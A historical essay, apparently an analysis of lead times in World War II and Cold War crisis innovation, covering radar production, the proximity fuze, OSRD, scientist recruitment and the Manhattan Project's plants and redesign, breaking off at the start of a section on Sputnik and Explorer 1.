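Handing a rough working model to a manufacturer for quantity production proved much harder than scientists had expected. Few companies had the experience to build microwave equipment, and those that did already had other war contracts. Each new manufacturer needed specifications, test equipment, special tools and engineers who understood the device. Even an accurate copy of a prototype might not perform as well as the original.

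Gross and Sampat describe how companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a radar and prepare the drawings, then built and tested prototypes before setting up production lines. Late in the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from the beginning. Suppliers came from unlikely industries. A maker of car locks, for example, produced the metal channels that carried microwaves inside the sets.

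### Sets built by hand

Bush's committee set up a model shop in November 1941 to build small numbers of radars while factories prepared for mass production. On December 15 the Army asked it for 50 harbor-defense sets. Five of them went to North Africa with the invasion of November 1942, eleven months after the request, and became the first microwave ground radars used in combat.

Hand-building saved time most clearly with the Microwave Early Warning radar, a very large set that could detect aircraft at about 190 miles. General Electric received an order for 100 in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory built five by hand, about a year faster, and the first reached England in January 1944, in time to direct fighters during the Normandy landings. Those five were the only sets available during the war.

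These rush orders were expensive, though, taking 22 percent of the money OSRD's radar division allocated between 1943 and 1945. They also took up the time of scientists, who often had to follow the sets overseas because nobody else could install or repair them. Early in 1942, some industrial members of the committee overseeing the laboratory had objected that it was taking on work that companies should do. The early-warning radar suggests these members were wrong about small, urgent orders, but the laboratory still relied on industry to make sets in large numbers.

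Early delivery helped only if commanders wanted the equipment. One of the five early-warning sets stayed in its crates on Saipan for months because American commanders considered the island's existing air defenses adequate. On November 27, 1944, Japanese aircraft approached below the existing radar's coverage. That raid and the ones that followed destroyed eleven B-29 bombers. The set did not become fully operational until January 3, 1945, and the delay wasted much of the year saved by building it by hand.

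Lead times remained significant even after the laboratory had grown and gained experience. In February 1944 the Navy asked for an airborne radar that could see over the horizon and send its picture to a ship. The project grew into the largest in the laboratory's history, and the first production system arrived thirteen months after the request, too late to affect the war.

### How much time the British work saved

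The magnetron was on the critical path for American microwave radar. Without a tube of similar power, scientists could not have tested a practical set, and manufacturers would have had nothing to copy.

No one can know how long the Americans would have needed to invent their own magnetron, but the Navy's earlier radar offers a rough comparison. The Navy assigned an engineer to pulse radar in January 1934 and signed its first production contract, for only six sets, in October 1939. The Radiation Laboratory reached the same stage in less than eight months, but it had wartime money, many more scientists and the results of the earlier American work. It seems plausible that the magnetron saved a year or more, but these dates can't prove it.

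The lead time to the attack of August 1942 was 21 months by the American dates, but 30 months if counted from the invention of the magnetron in February 1940. British scientists continued to help after handing over the magnetron, especially by telling the Americans which problems were most urgent. But the Americans still had to do most of the work of engineering sets for production and training crews.

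### The proximity fuze

Before the proximity fuze, an anti-aircraft shell had to hit an aircraft directly or explode at a time set before firing. The new fuze was a radio in the nose of the shell that detected waves reflected from the target. It had to be tiny and able to survive being fired from a gun.

The proximity fuze project began in August 1940, when Captain Gilbert Hoover told Bush's committee at a meeting that the Navy needed such a fuze. The committee gave the work to Section T, a group under the physicist Merle Tuve, who in the 1920s had helped develop the pulse technique behind radar. The fuze was tested aboard ship in 1942, and the cruiser *Helena* first used it successfully in battle in January 1943, 29 months after Hoover's request.

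According to Allard's *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, the program's strength was that one group oversaw everything from basic research to pilot production, testing and quality control. The people making technical decisions could also spend money. Section T's staff worked closely with suppliers and later went to war zones to help introduce the fuze.

Relations with the military were good but took effort to establish. In September 1941, when the research was well advanced, Tuve demanded "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers, complaining that his civilian staff could not foresee every difficulty on their own. Commander William Parsons became the main link with the Navy's technical experts and later helped bring the fuze into the fleet.

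The Navy's first production contract was worth $85 million, more than three times the $26.4 million that OSRD authorized for Section T's contracts during the entire war. Allard credits the contract to Admiral G. F. Hussey, who took over the Bureau of Ordnance after its previous chief left in 1943. Since the *Helena* had already used the fuze in January 1943, either Hussey backed the contract before he became chief or the first fuzes came from pilot production.

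Allard contrasts Section T with German research, in which competing groups often divided a project and military leaders failed to define what they needed. The contrast may be right, but he was a naval historian writing in the journal of the laboratory that had run Section T, and he relied partly on interviews with its staff. One successful program also can't show which of its features mattered most.

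The fuze was probably easier for troops to adopt than radar, because it went on shells for existing guns, while radar needed trained operators and new tactics. The two worked especially well together. In the summer of 1944, gunners defending England from the V-1 used both the SCR-584 radar and proximity-fuzed shells.

### OSRD as a model

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, argue that OSRD is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project for some of the urgent technical problems people want governments to solve. The Manhattan Project, which took over OSRD's uranium research in 1943, had a single goal and a single customer, while OSRD ran dozens of programs for many users. OSRD directed these programs centrally, but most of the work was done elsewhere.

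They think its methods are most useful in an acute crisis. A new agency with little bureaucracy can start projects quickly, work with users to choose problems, and follow a device into production and use. It can also pay for several approaches at once when nobody knows which will work. Radar development mostly did not require several approaches, because the basic science was well understood and engineers could improve one set after another.

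Research on one production method can discourage investment in another. OSRD supported work on synthetic penicillin while drug companies tried to produce natural penicillin from mold. Some companies allegedly hesitated to build plants because a synthetic version might make the plants obsolete. Natural penicillin still succeeded, and by June 1945 monthly output was nearly 650 billion units, enough for about 650,000 patients.

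Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, identify four other choices that involved tradeoffs: who sets priorities, how widely to spread the money, who owns the patents, and how to manage the disruption to other research. OSRD put speed and quality ahead of spreading the money widely. MIT alone received 23 percent of OSRD's research funds, almost all for radar.

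Gross and Sampat also describe the model's limits. OSRD's main customer was the American military, whereas limiting climate change would require private firms and people around the world to adopt new technology. Research capacity is now spread among far more institutions than in 1940, which makes central coordination harder. OSRD also depended on earlier basic science, and James Conant, one of its leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the agency, some of whom wanted to promote their own views about postwar science.

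Radar and the proximity fuze are also two of OSRD's greatest successes, so their lead times are probably shorter than those of a typical project. OSRD's malaria program, by contrast, supported research on more than 14,000 compounds and helped produce chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war but arrived too late for wartime use. The troops instead took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, once researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

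## Finding and moving scientists and engineers

The Radiation Laboratory began radar research less than four weeks after MIT agreed to host it in October 1940. In that time the organizers had to find physicists, tell them about a secret project and persuade them to leave their universities. They relied mainly on people they knew. The US government was only starting to compile a national list of scientists, and they could not wait for it.

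### Recruiting through colleagues

Ernest Lawrence, a nuclear physicist at Berkeley, declined to direct the laboratory but used his many contacts to help staff it. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester, another nuclear physicist, took the job. He went to a seminar in Indiana to sound out possible recruits, among them Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, who became associate director.

The organizers were also lucky that MIT was already due to hold a conference on nuclear physics from October 28 to November 2. The Mineralogical Society of America's announcement, *Conference on Applied Nuclear Physics* (1940), described a meeting between physicists and scientists in fields such as biology and geology. Some 600 physicists came, according to Wikipedia's *Lee A. DuBridge*. At lunches in a Boston club, selected guests signed secrecy agreements before hearing what the laboratory would do. MIT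 Lincoln Laboratory, a later defense laboratory at the same university, reports that the core staff had signed up by the end of the conference. By mid-December the Radiation Laboratory had about 30 physicists, three guards, two stockroom men and a secretary.

Early recruits brought in others. Robert Bacher of Cornell visited around Christmas 1940 and decided to join. His colleague Gerald Tape, who worked on Cornell's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, followed in February 1942. Tape recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* that he had known nothing about radar beforehand.

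### Why nuclear physicists could build radar

The organizers wanted nuclear physicists because building accelerators had taught them high-frequency techniques, according to Wikipedia's article on the laboratory. A cyclotron, one type of accelerator, bends the path of particles in a vacuum with a magnetic field and speeds them up with a voltage that reverses millions of times a second. Its builders had to produce powerful high-frequency currents, maintain a vacuum and get unreliable electrical equipment to work. The magnetron in a microwave radar also uses a magnetic field to steer electrons in a vacuum. Nuclear physicists also had practice detecting very short electrical pulses, which they used to count particles.

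They therefore had to learn a new purpose more than new techniques. They could also change subjects again. AIP's *Edwin McMillan* describes a Berkeley cyclotron physicist who moved from radar at MIT to underwater sound in San Diego and then to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

Their skills were less useful outside the laboratory. Radar scientists underestimated how hard it would be to hand a prototype to a manufacturer, and the academic scientists at Los Alamos had little experience with supplies and purchasing. A physicist also could not easily replace a metallurgist. The recruits were unusually able, and the organizers had picked them for this work, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly an average physicist could have switched.

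### National registers

Britain began listing its scientists before the war. The physiologist A. V. Hill, secretary of the Royal Society, wrote to the universities to ask for the names and specialties of their scientific staff and students, past and present. According to the International Churchill Society (2022), this information formed a Central Register of about 7,000 scientists.

The Ministry of Labour's register also covered other professions. Hansard's *Central Register*, a minister's answer in Parliament, reports 6,456 volunteers in scientific research and 20,907 in general engineering as of July 22, 1939. Professional institutions helped to compile the register, and a specialist committee advised on each section. In July 1940 the government ordered chemists, physicists and engineers, among others, to register. Hansard (1944) puts the number registered under these orders at over 135,000.

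Scientists on the register generally had to be released from existing jobs before they could take up new work. In November 1940 the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, told Parliament that practically all of the 28,423 scientists on the register had jobs, and that its function was to transfer the best-qualified people who could be spared (Hansard). By May 1941 a member of Parliament was complaining that the register was "running very dry" in some categories (Hansard, *Retired Scientists and Technicians*).

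The American equivalent, the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, began in the summer of 1940. *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a Brazilian article on the Roster, explains that the federal government had realized it had no organized source of information about such personnel. The staff sent out questionnaires and recorded the answers on punch cards. In a letter of January 16, 1941, quoted in a Swann Galleries auction catalogue, Roosevelt praised the director's practical way of building the index. By then the Radiation Laboratory had picked up its first radar echoes.

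A register could show what someone had studied, but not how good he was or whether his employer would let him go. Colleagues could judge ability, which may have mattered a great deal. Baxter (1968), the official historian of OSRD, argued in *Scientists Against Time* that one outstanding scientist would succeed where ten mediocre ones would fail. But recruiting through colleagues misses people they don't know and keeps returning to the same few names.

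Registers were more useful for finding junior staff in large numbers. Secrecy rules prevented Los Alamos from sending its own recruiters to universities, so from late 1943 M. H. Trytten of the National Roster spent part of his time over several months visiting campuses and hiring young scientists for the laboratory. Even then, much of the Roster's contribution came from having an official who could travel and judge candidates in person. The United States kept a similar register after the war, but *Some results of the 1962 physics roster* (Barisch, 1964) notes that its value as a source of statistics had overshadowed its original purpose as an emergency pool.

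### Getting people released for Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, tried to recruit scientists who were already doing war work. On November 2, 1942, he asked James Conant, chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, for three physicists: Bacher and Raymond Herb, who were at the Radiation Laboratory, and Franz Kurie, who was at a Navy laboratory in San Diego. Oppenheimer thought it would be improper to approach the men or their directors himself, so he wanted Conant to arrange their release first. Bacher came, but neither Kurie nor Herb was among the principal scientists at the start.

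According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit. Bacher promised to resign as soon as the Army put the scientists under military control, which it never did. The first staff reached New Mexico on March 15, and laboratory space became available in April and May. About six months passed between Oppenheimer's request and a usable laboratory, much longer than the Radiation Laboratory took to start. But the Radiation Laboratory could use rooms at MIT, while Los Alamos needed new buildings on a remote mesa.

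Oppenheimer saved time by recruiting whole groups along with their equipment. A team from Princeton went to Harvard to learn how to run its cyclotron, then took the machine apart and shipped it west. Other groups brought accelerators from Wisconsin and Illinois. In April, newcomers heard lectures on what physicists already knew about the bomb, followed by two weeks of conferences to plan the research.

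### Did the first projects take the best people?

A project that starts early can hire the best people before anyone else needs them. Later projects must take those who remain or bargain for the release of people already hired. Los Alamos is a good test of this effect, because most American scientists were already busy with the war when it opened, 28 months after the Radiation Laboratory began work.

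The argument is weak for senior scientists. Besides Bacher, Los Alamos took the theorist Hans Bethe from the Radiation Laboratory. Kenneth Bainbridge, one of that laboratory's first recruits, later ran the test of the first atomic bomb. Los Alamos needed only a few senior people, and many of them were eager to come. Britain sent about twenty more. But keeping senior scientists was not always easy. According to AIP's *Edward Condon*, Condon had attended the 1940 conference and worked on microwave radar. He left Los Alamos in May 1943.

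The argument is stronger for junior scientists, technicians and metallurgists. Many of the most suitable chemists and metallurgists were already working elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, and nobody had the authority to decide which of its laboratories needed them most.

Starting late also had an advantage, because other teams were finishing their work. Atomic Archive describes how Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, moved scientists to Los Alamos in the fall of 1944 to relieve its shortages. Oppenheimer also arranged to use a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology that had almost completed its own research. Its scientists had learned to engineer weapons during the war, so nobody could have hired such a team in 1940. The group also came with its own workshops and purchasing staff.

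Los Alamos, however, had advantages that most latecomers lacked. Roosevelt had given the bomb program the highest priority, and Conant could ask other laboratories to release people. Without such backing, a late project would probably have failed to recruit the best staff from laboratories that had started earlier. Each transfer was also a loss to another project. Bacher, for example, held a responsible position in radar when Oppenheimer asked for him.

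### How quickly the laboratories grew

The doubling times below are averages between the two counts, calculated as for aircraft output. The Radiation Laboratory's final figure comes from Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, and the town figures from Truslow (1973), in *Manhattan District History*.

| Group | First count | Last count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory, all staff | 36 in mid-December 1940 | 3,897 in August 1945 | 8 months |
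| Los Alamos, chemistry and metallurgy | About 20 in June 1943 | About 400 at the 1945 peak | 4–6 months |
| Los Alamos, whole town | 1,500 in January 1943 | 5,675 at the end of 1944 | 12 months |
| Los Alamos, whole town | 5,675 at the end of 1944 | 8,200 during 1945 | Up to 23 months |

The working population of Los Alamos doubled about every nine months on average, which implies roughly ninefold growth between March 1943 and August 1945. The town's population figures are a poor measure of the laboratory's growth because in January 1943 nearly everyone in town was a construction worker, and later counts include families and soldiers.

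The total staff of both laboratories grew at about the same rate as American aircraft output in 1940–1942. But these totals include guards, clerks and machinists, and scientists were a declining share of new employees at Los Alamos, so the number of scientists grew more slowly than the total.

Housing was a bottleneck at Los Alamos. Planners had expected about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. By the summer of 1943 the houses were full, and the laboratory had to put people in a lodge fourteen miles away. It later offered bonuses to machinists who would come without their families.

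### The draft, security clearance and pay

Most scientific and technical employees at Los Alamos were under thirty and therefore likely to be drafted. The laboratory had to ask for deferments without telling draft officials what the men did. Across the country, officials granted thousands of deferments to experts in weapons research, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide.

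In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. Los Alamos had a small but essential group of men that age. The Army drafted them and sent them back to the laboratory in uniform, in its Special Engineer Detachment. This unit also supplied technically trained soldiers to fill jobs for which the laboratory could not find civilians. In November 1943 the laboratory learned that a group of soldiers finishing Army-sponsored college courses would be available to it at the beginning of 1944.

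The detachment had 1,823 men at Los Alamos by October 1945. In May of that year, 29 percent of its members had college degrees, including a few doctorates. The scheme kept many technical workers out of less suitable assignments, but it caused friction. Married soldiers could not bring their wives to live with them, as their civilian colleagues could, and long hours in the laboratory clashed with barracks duties. Truslow adds that other troops resented the detachment's rapid promotions, especially since many of its men had no basic training.

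Germany drafted thousands of scientists because its leaders expected a short war. Baxter reports that it released several thousand of them in 1943, too late to have much effect. Baxter was OSRD's official historian and had some reason to flatter the American system, but William Osenberg, the German official responsible for reviewing university research staff, also blamed Germany's defeat on its failure to make full use of its scientists.

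Security clearance at Los Alamos was slow, especially in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory got permission to supplement the formal procedure by letting staff vouch for one another. Personal networks helped with clearance as well as recruitment, though this made security depend partly on friends' judgment.

The laboratory submitted a salary plan in June 1943 but did not get approval until February 2, 1944, and it had no promotion system in the meantime. Technicians hired at market rates often earned more than young scientists, whose pay depended on their degrees and years of experience.

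### Short courses

A doctorate takes several years, so projects that needed results by 1943 or 1944 had to take researchers from other fields. Short courses could train some of the people who supported those researchers. The government started Engineering Defense Training in 1940 and later broadened it into Engineering, Science, and Management War Training. In the first year, 144 institutions offered college-level courses at a cost of about $6.1 million, according to the U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training*.

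Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *ESMDT Courses* (1941) describes professors commuting to Springfield to teach evening courses. Foremanship had 86 students, engineering metals 55, general accounting 34 and cost accounting 32. Dartmouth also taught radio engineering, but most of these subjects prepared people to run factories and could not qualify them for physics research.

The armed forces also needed people who understood the new equipment. The Harvard Crimson's *Officers' Training Has Stressed Radar Work* reports that Harvard's engineering school enrolled 4,230 officers in one academic year, most of whom studied radar. Such training addressed the shortage of skilled operators and maintenance crews that had held back early radar squadrons.

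Some engineers learned on the job. In an appendix to Truslow's history, Edward Wilder recalls that the Navy sent him to Los Alamos in March 1944 to work out how to machine high explosives. He understood that nobody had done this before, so although his engineering degree gave him a foundation, no course could have taught him the procedure.

### The cost to universities

Universities lost teachers to the war laboratories and students to the armed forces. Sir Hector Hetherington, head of the University of Glasgow, warned Americans that "you cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist," according to Time's *Science Technical Deferment*. Officials later sought temporary deferments for engineering students.

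In April 1944 Ray Lyman Wilbur, the chancellor of Stanford, said that the number of science students was less than a third of normal, according to a press report retold in The Ration Card's *Deferment Urged for Students* (2019). Wilbur was asking for more deferments, so he had reason to stress the shortage. Vannevar Bush, who wanted more federal support for science, told President Truman in 1947 that American science was fragile. Stone, a historian of the student draft, agrees that the war "decimated the field" even as it raised the status of science.

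Spending on education, such as the American effort after Sputnik, can replace lost researchers, but only after a long delay. A student who left college for the Army in 1943 and returned in 1946 might still have needed two years for a first degree and four for a doctorate, finishing in 1952.

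## The Manhattan Project: building factories before the design was settled

Most of the workers on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, built or ran factories. More than 90 percent of the project's money went to plants and to making the bomb's explosive material, and less than 10 percent to the weapon itself. Its leaders ordered the plants before anyone knew whether the processes inside them would work on a large scale.

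The first atomic bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Its lead time depends on which event marks the start. The intervals below use dates from Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy.

| Clock starts | Date | Time to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein writes to Roosevelt about a possible bomb | August 2, 1939 | 5 years 11 months |
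| Roosevelt tells Bush to find out if a bomb can be built | October 9, 1941 | 3 years 9 months |
| Roosevelt gives the Army the job of building the plants | June 17, 1942 | 3 years 1 month |
| Groves takes command | September 17, 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
| Builders break ground for the first uranium plant | February 18, 1943 | 2 years 5 months |
| Builders break ground for the first plutonium reactor at Hanford | August 27, 1943 | 1 year 11 months |

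The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's length, about three years, starts from the Army's arrival. That is fair for the industrial effort, but it leaves out almost three years of earlier research that established what the Army should build. The shortest interval covers only building and operating the reactor complex that made the plutonium for the test.

### The slow phase and the MAUD report

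In December 1938 German chemists discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to warn him that this might make a bomb possible. Roosevelt heard about the letter ten weeks later and set up a Uranium Committee, whose first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the American work in 1939 and 1940.

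Officials had some reason to be cautious. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." The most promising material was uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of uranium, which makes up only 0.7 percent of the natural metal. One of the magnetic machines of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of it. In May 1941 reviewers led by the physicist Arthur Compton told Bush that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, but Bush wanted research that would help in a war he expected soon.

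Two months later Bush received a draft report from a British committee codenamed MAUD. The committee calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion. It thought that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October without waiting for a new American review. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to begin production without further permission. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence."

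The MAUD report was right that a bomb was feasible, but it was too optimistic about the schedule. The bomb took four years, as Compton's discouraging review had implied. The British were also wrong about how to make the fissile material, recommending gaseous diffusion and dismissing three other processes that the Americans later used. Their report mattered because it gave Bush and Roosevelt specific plans from scientists they trusted, which made them willing to spend money.

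### Several routes at once

At-risk investment means paying for later stages, such as factories, before earlier stages have shown that the product works. The Manhattan Project took this approach further than any program described so far.

The project's leaders could make the explosive material by separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, or by using a nuclear reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that chemists would then extract. In spring 1942 they were considering three separation methods as well as the reactor, and could not tell which would be quickest. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Conant's warning that by dropping some of them "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously."

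Pursuing several routes at once raises the chance that at least one will work. Suppose each route has a 50 percent chance of producing enough material in time, and that the routes succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is 75 percent with two routes and 87.5 percent with three. A fourth adds only about six percentage points. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, later concluded that running more than three or four attempts in parallel brings little extra benefit.

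In practice, the routes competed for the same engineers and equipment, so they were not independent. The material was also useless without a suitable bomb design.

The leaders then committed money in this order:

1. In November 1942 they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept breaking, and kept the other three processes.
2. They decided to go straight from the laboratory to full-size plants, without first building pilot plants to test the equipment.
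3. On December 1 Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.
4. Builders broke ground for the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943, four weeks before engineers settled its design.
5. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected. Groves decided in September to double the size of Y-12, which had not yet run.

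Groves could not plan the plants' capacity properly. In October 1942 he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

DuPont insisted on a small trial reactor, X-10, at Oak Ridge. It first ran on November 4, 1943, ten weeks after builders broke ground at Hanford, in Washington State. X-10 was cooled by air and the Hanford reactors by water, so it could not test the whole design, but it still proved extremely valuable.

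### From ground-breaking to useful output

The first three plants below were at Oak Ridge.

| Plant | Process | Start | First useful output | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Magnets separate the two forms of uranium | Ground-breaking, February 18, 1943 | About 200 grams of partly enriched uranium by the end of February 1944 | 12 months |
| K-25 | Uranium gas passes through porous barriers | Construction, September 27, 1943 | Production begins March 12, 1945 | 17 months |
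| S-50 | Heat separates uranium in tall pipes | Order, June 21, 1944 | Operation begins March 1945 | About 9 months |
| Hanford B reactor | Reactor makes plutonium | Ground-breaking, August 27, 1943 | First plutonium reaches Los Alamos, February 2, 1945 | 17 months |

These dates mark first output, which was tiny. Y-12's first 200 grams were only 12 percent uranium-235, or about 24 grams, compared with the ten kilograms in the MAUD estimate. Lenfle dates the start of production at K-25 to January 1945, which would shorten its interval to about 16 months. Finished sections of S-50 were also producing small amounts before March.

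Skipping the pilot stage made Y-12's start very difficult. Groves had demanded that the first "racetrack," an oval of magnets and vacuum tanks, be running by July 1, 1943. When it started that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down in December and had the magnet coils sent back to the manufacturer. Y-12's *Operations start and shipments begin* dates the formal start of operations to January 27, 1944, and foreign matter in the pipes disrupted that run too. The first four racetracks were not all running at once until April.

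The decision not to wait for a pilot plant probably still saved time. X-10 took about nine months from ground-breaking to operation. If Y-12 had waited for a pilot plant that took as long, and its builders had then needed the same eight months to get the first racetrack ready for testing, that racetrack would have started around July 1944. Four racetracks were actually running three months earlier. This estimate also assumes that the pilot plant would have removed all the faults.

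K-25 needed barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and builders began putting up the plant before anyone could make good barriers. In late summer 1943 Groves reduced the plant's task from full to partial enrichment.

S-50 was a late addition. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing its process separately because Roosevelt wanted the bomb to be an Army program. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that the process could still be useful even if it enriched uranium only slightly, because Y-12 could finish the enrichment. Doubling the share of uranium-235 in the uranium fed into Y-12 would roughly double the amount the same machines could collect. The three plants had begun as competing alternatives, but by April 1945 the best arrangement was to pass uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12.

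### Workforce and cost

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the project's peak employment as 125,310, in June 1944. The project reached that size in 22 months. Construction employment peaked in early 1944, after which the main task was to staff the finished plants. K-25 had about 12,000 operating workers, and Y-12 needed almost 22,000 by spring 1945.

Peak employment greatly understates how many people the project had to recruit. Among construction workers, average monthly turnover was 17 percent at Oak Ridge and 20 percent at Hanford. At 20 percent, an employer must hire 2,000 people a month to keep a workforce of 10,000. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Only 2 percent of the construction workers who resigned at Hanford complained about wages. Illness, family problems and poor conditions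 were much more common reasons, so higher pay alone might not have kept many of them.

The usual cost figure is $2.2 billion. This covers spending through the end of 1946, according to monthly accounts from the project's official history that a reader posted below Wellerstein's article. Spending through the end of July 1945 was about $1.7 billion. K-25 alone cost about $500 million.

### Xenon at Hanford

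The B reactor started up on the night of September 26–27, 1944. After about three hours at high power, its output began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. It started again the next morning, then lost power as before.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium atoms split. It absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them, which stopped the chain reaction. When the xenon decayed, the reaction resumed.

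DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many more fuel tubes than the scientists thought it needed, and some scientists had complained that this was too cautious. Operators could now overcome the effect of the xenon by loading the extra tubes with uranium. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, says that the B reactor consequently did not reach full power until February 1945. The next two reactors started in December and February with full loads of fuel.

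Without the spare tubes, the delay could have been much longer. Once a reactor had run, radiation made many of its parts impossible to repair, so engineers would have struggled to enlarge B. They would also have had to redesign the other two reactors during construction.

### The redesign of 1944

The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another. Los Alamos expected it to work with both uranium and plutonium. As a backup, a small group studied implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

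In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from X-10. Atoms in this plutonium split spontaneously about five times as often as those in earlier samples, made with a cyclotron. The chain reaction would therefore start before the gun had brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. Scientists kept testing until July, when they abandoned the plutonium gun.

By the end of June the project had spent about $800 million, almost half of what it would spend before the test. Its only working design used uranium-235, and it had far too little of that. It expected plenty of plutonium but had no working design for it. Backing several routes had not prevented this mismatch, because each material needed a different design.

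Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within two weeks and put most of its effort into implosion. His spare capacity was the small backup group that had been working since 1943 and the scientists he could move from the plutonium gun. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested during a visit in late 1943 how faster implosion could make the bomb more efficient. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the beginning of March 1945 and tested it in July, a year after giving up the gun.

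X-10 probably saved more time here than it did as a pilot plant for Hanford. Hanford's own plutonium did not reach Los Alamos until February 1945. If the scientists had discovered the problem only then, they would have lost about ten months, and the bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended.

### What other programs gave up

The project was small by most national measures. It cost a little under 1 percent of American war spending and employed about 0.2 percent of the labor force at its peak. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the project's first four bombs at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, an average of $5 billion each. The United States spent $64 billion on tanks and $31.5 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades.

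These totals understate the effect on other programs because the project took people and equipment that money could not quickly replace. Los Alamos hired physicists from radar laboratories, and DuPont planned to move staff from its explosives work. Y-12 needed electronic tubes, generators and regulators that were already in short supply. Within two days of taking command, Groves obtained a better priority rating, which let the project get supplies ahead of programs with lower ratings. The losses to other programs are hard to estimate because nobody knows what those programs would have done with the same people and parts.

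The Army avoided competing for the huge amount of copper that Y-12's magnets needed by borrowing almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. The silver would otherwise have stayed in storage. The timing of construction also helped, since the main wave of war-plant building had ended in the summer of 1942, before work began at Oak Ridge.

### Material or design?

The supply of uranium-235 determined when the uranium bomb was ready. Scientists settled the design in February 1945 and were confident enough to use it without a full test, but they did not have enough uranium-235 until about the end of July.

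The design and the material for the plutonium bomb were ready at almost the same time. Los Alamos settled the design around March, and plutonium began arriving in quantity in May. Chemists and metallurgists had only just worked out how to turn it into metal of the right shape. If either the design or the plutonium had been ready in January, the laboratory would still have had to wait for the other, so only an improvement that sped up both could have brought the test forward by many months.

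An earlier chain reaction might have saved time, because both Hanford and X-10 depended on Fermi's experiments, and X-10 supplied the samples that forced the redesign. Gosling reports that shortages of uranium and graphite delayed the Chicago reactor. The reactor eventually used 400 tons of graphite, but the Uranium Committee had asked for only four tons in November 1939. Larger orders in 1940 would have cost little compared with the later plants, and could have saved time in the same way as early orders for machine tools.

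Other delays also look avoidable. Americans had been in touch with the MAUD committee since autumn 1940, but the project changed direction only when the committee's draft report arrived in July 1941. In summer 1942 Colonel James Marshall, who ran the Army's part of the project before Groves, postponed buying the Tennessee site. Groves moved to acquire it within two days of his appointment.

Starting two years earlier would not have brought the bomb forward by two years. Chemists did not identify plutonium until February 1941, and nobody could have designed a plant to extract it without understanding its chemistry. The plants would still have taken a year or more to build, and in 1941 they would have competed with almost every other defense plant for tools and builders. The Army could have ordered S-50 sooner, since Bush and Conant knew about Abelson's work in 1942, but S-50 used steam from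 K-25's power plant, which was only nearing completion in mid-1944.

A saving of six months to a year seems plausible. The project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first bomb test. If the first bombs had been ready six months earlier, in early February 1945, the United States would still have been at war with Germany.

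## From Sputnik to the Moon landing

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its rocket was a missile built to reach the United States, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. The American responses took from four months to several years to produce results, depending mostly on how much already existed when officials decided to act.

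| Response | Result | Time after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1, the first US satellite | In orbit on January 31, 1958 | 4 months |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Created on February 7, 1958 | 4 months |
| National Defense Education Act | Signed on September 2, 1958 | 11 months |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Opened on October 1, 1958 | 12 months |
| Three-year doctoral fellowships under the Education Act | First fellows started in fall 1959 and could finish in mid-1962 | Nearly 5 years |

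### Explorer 1

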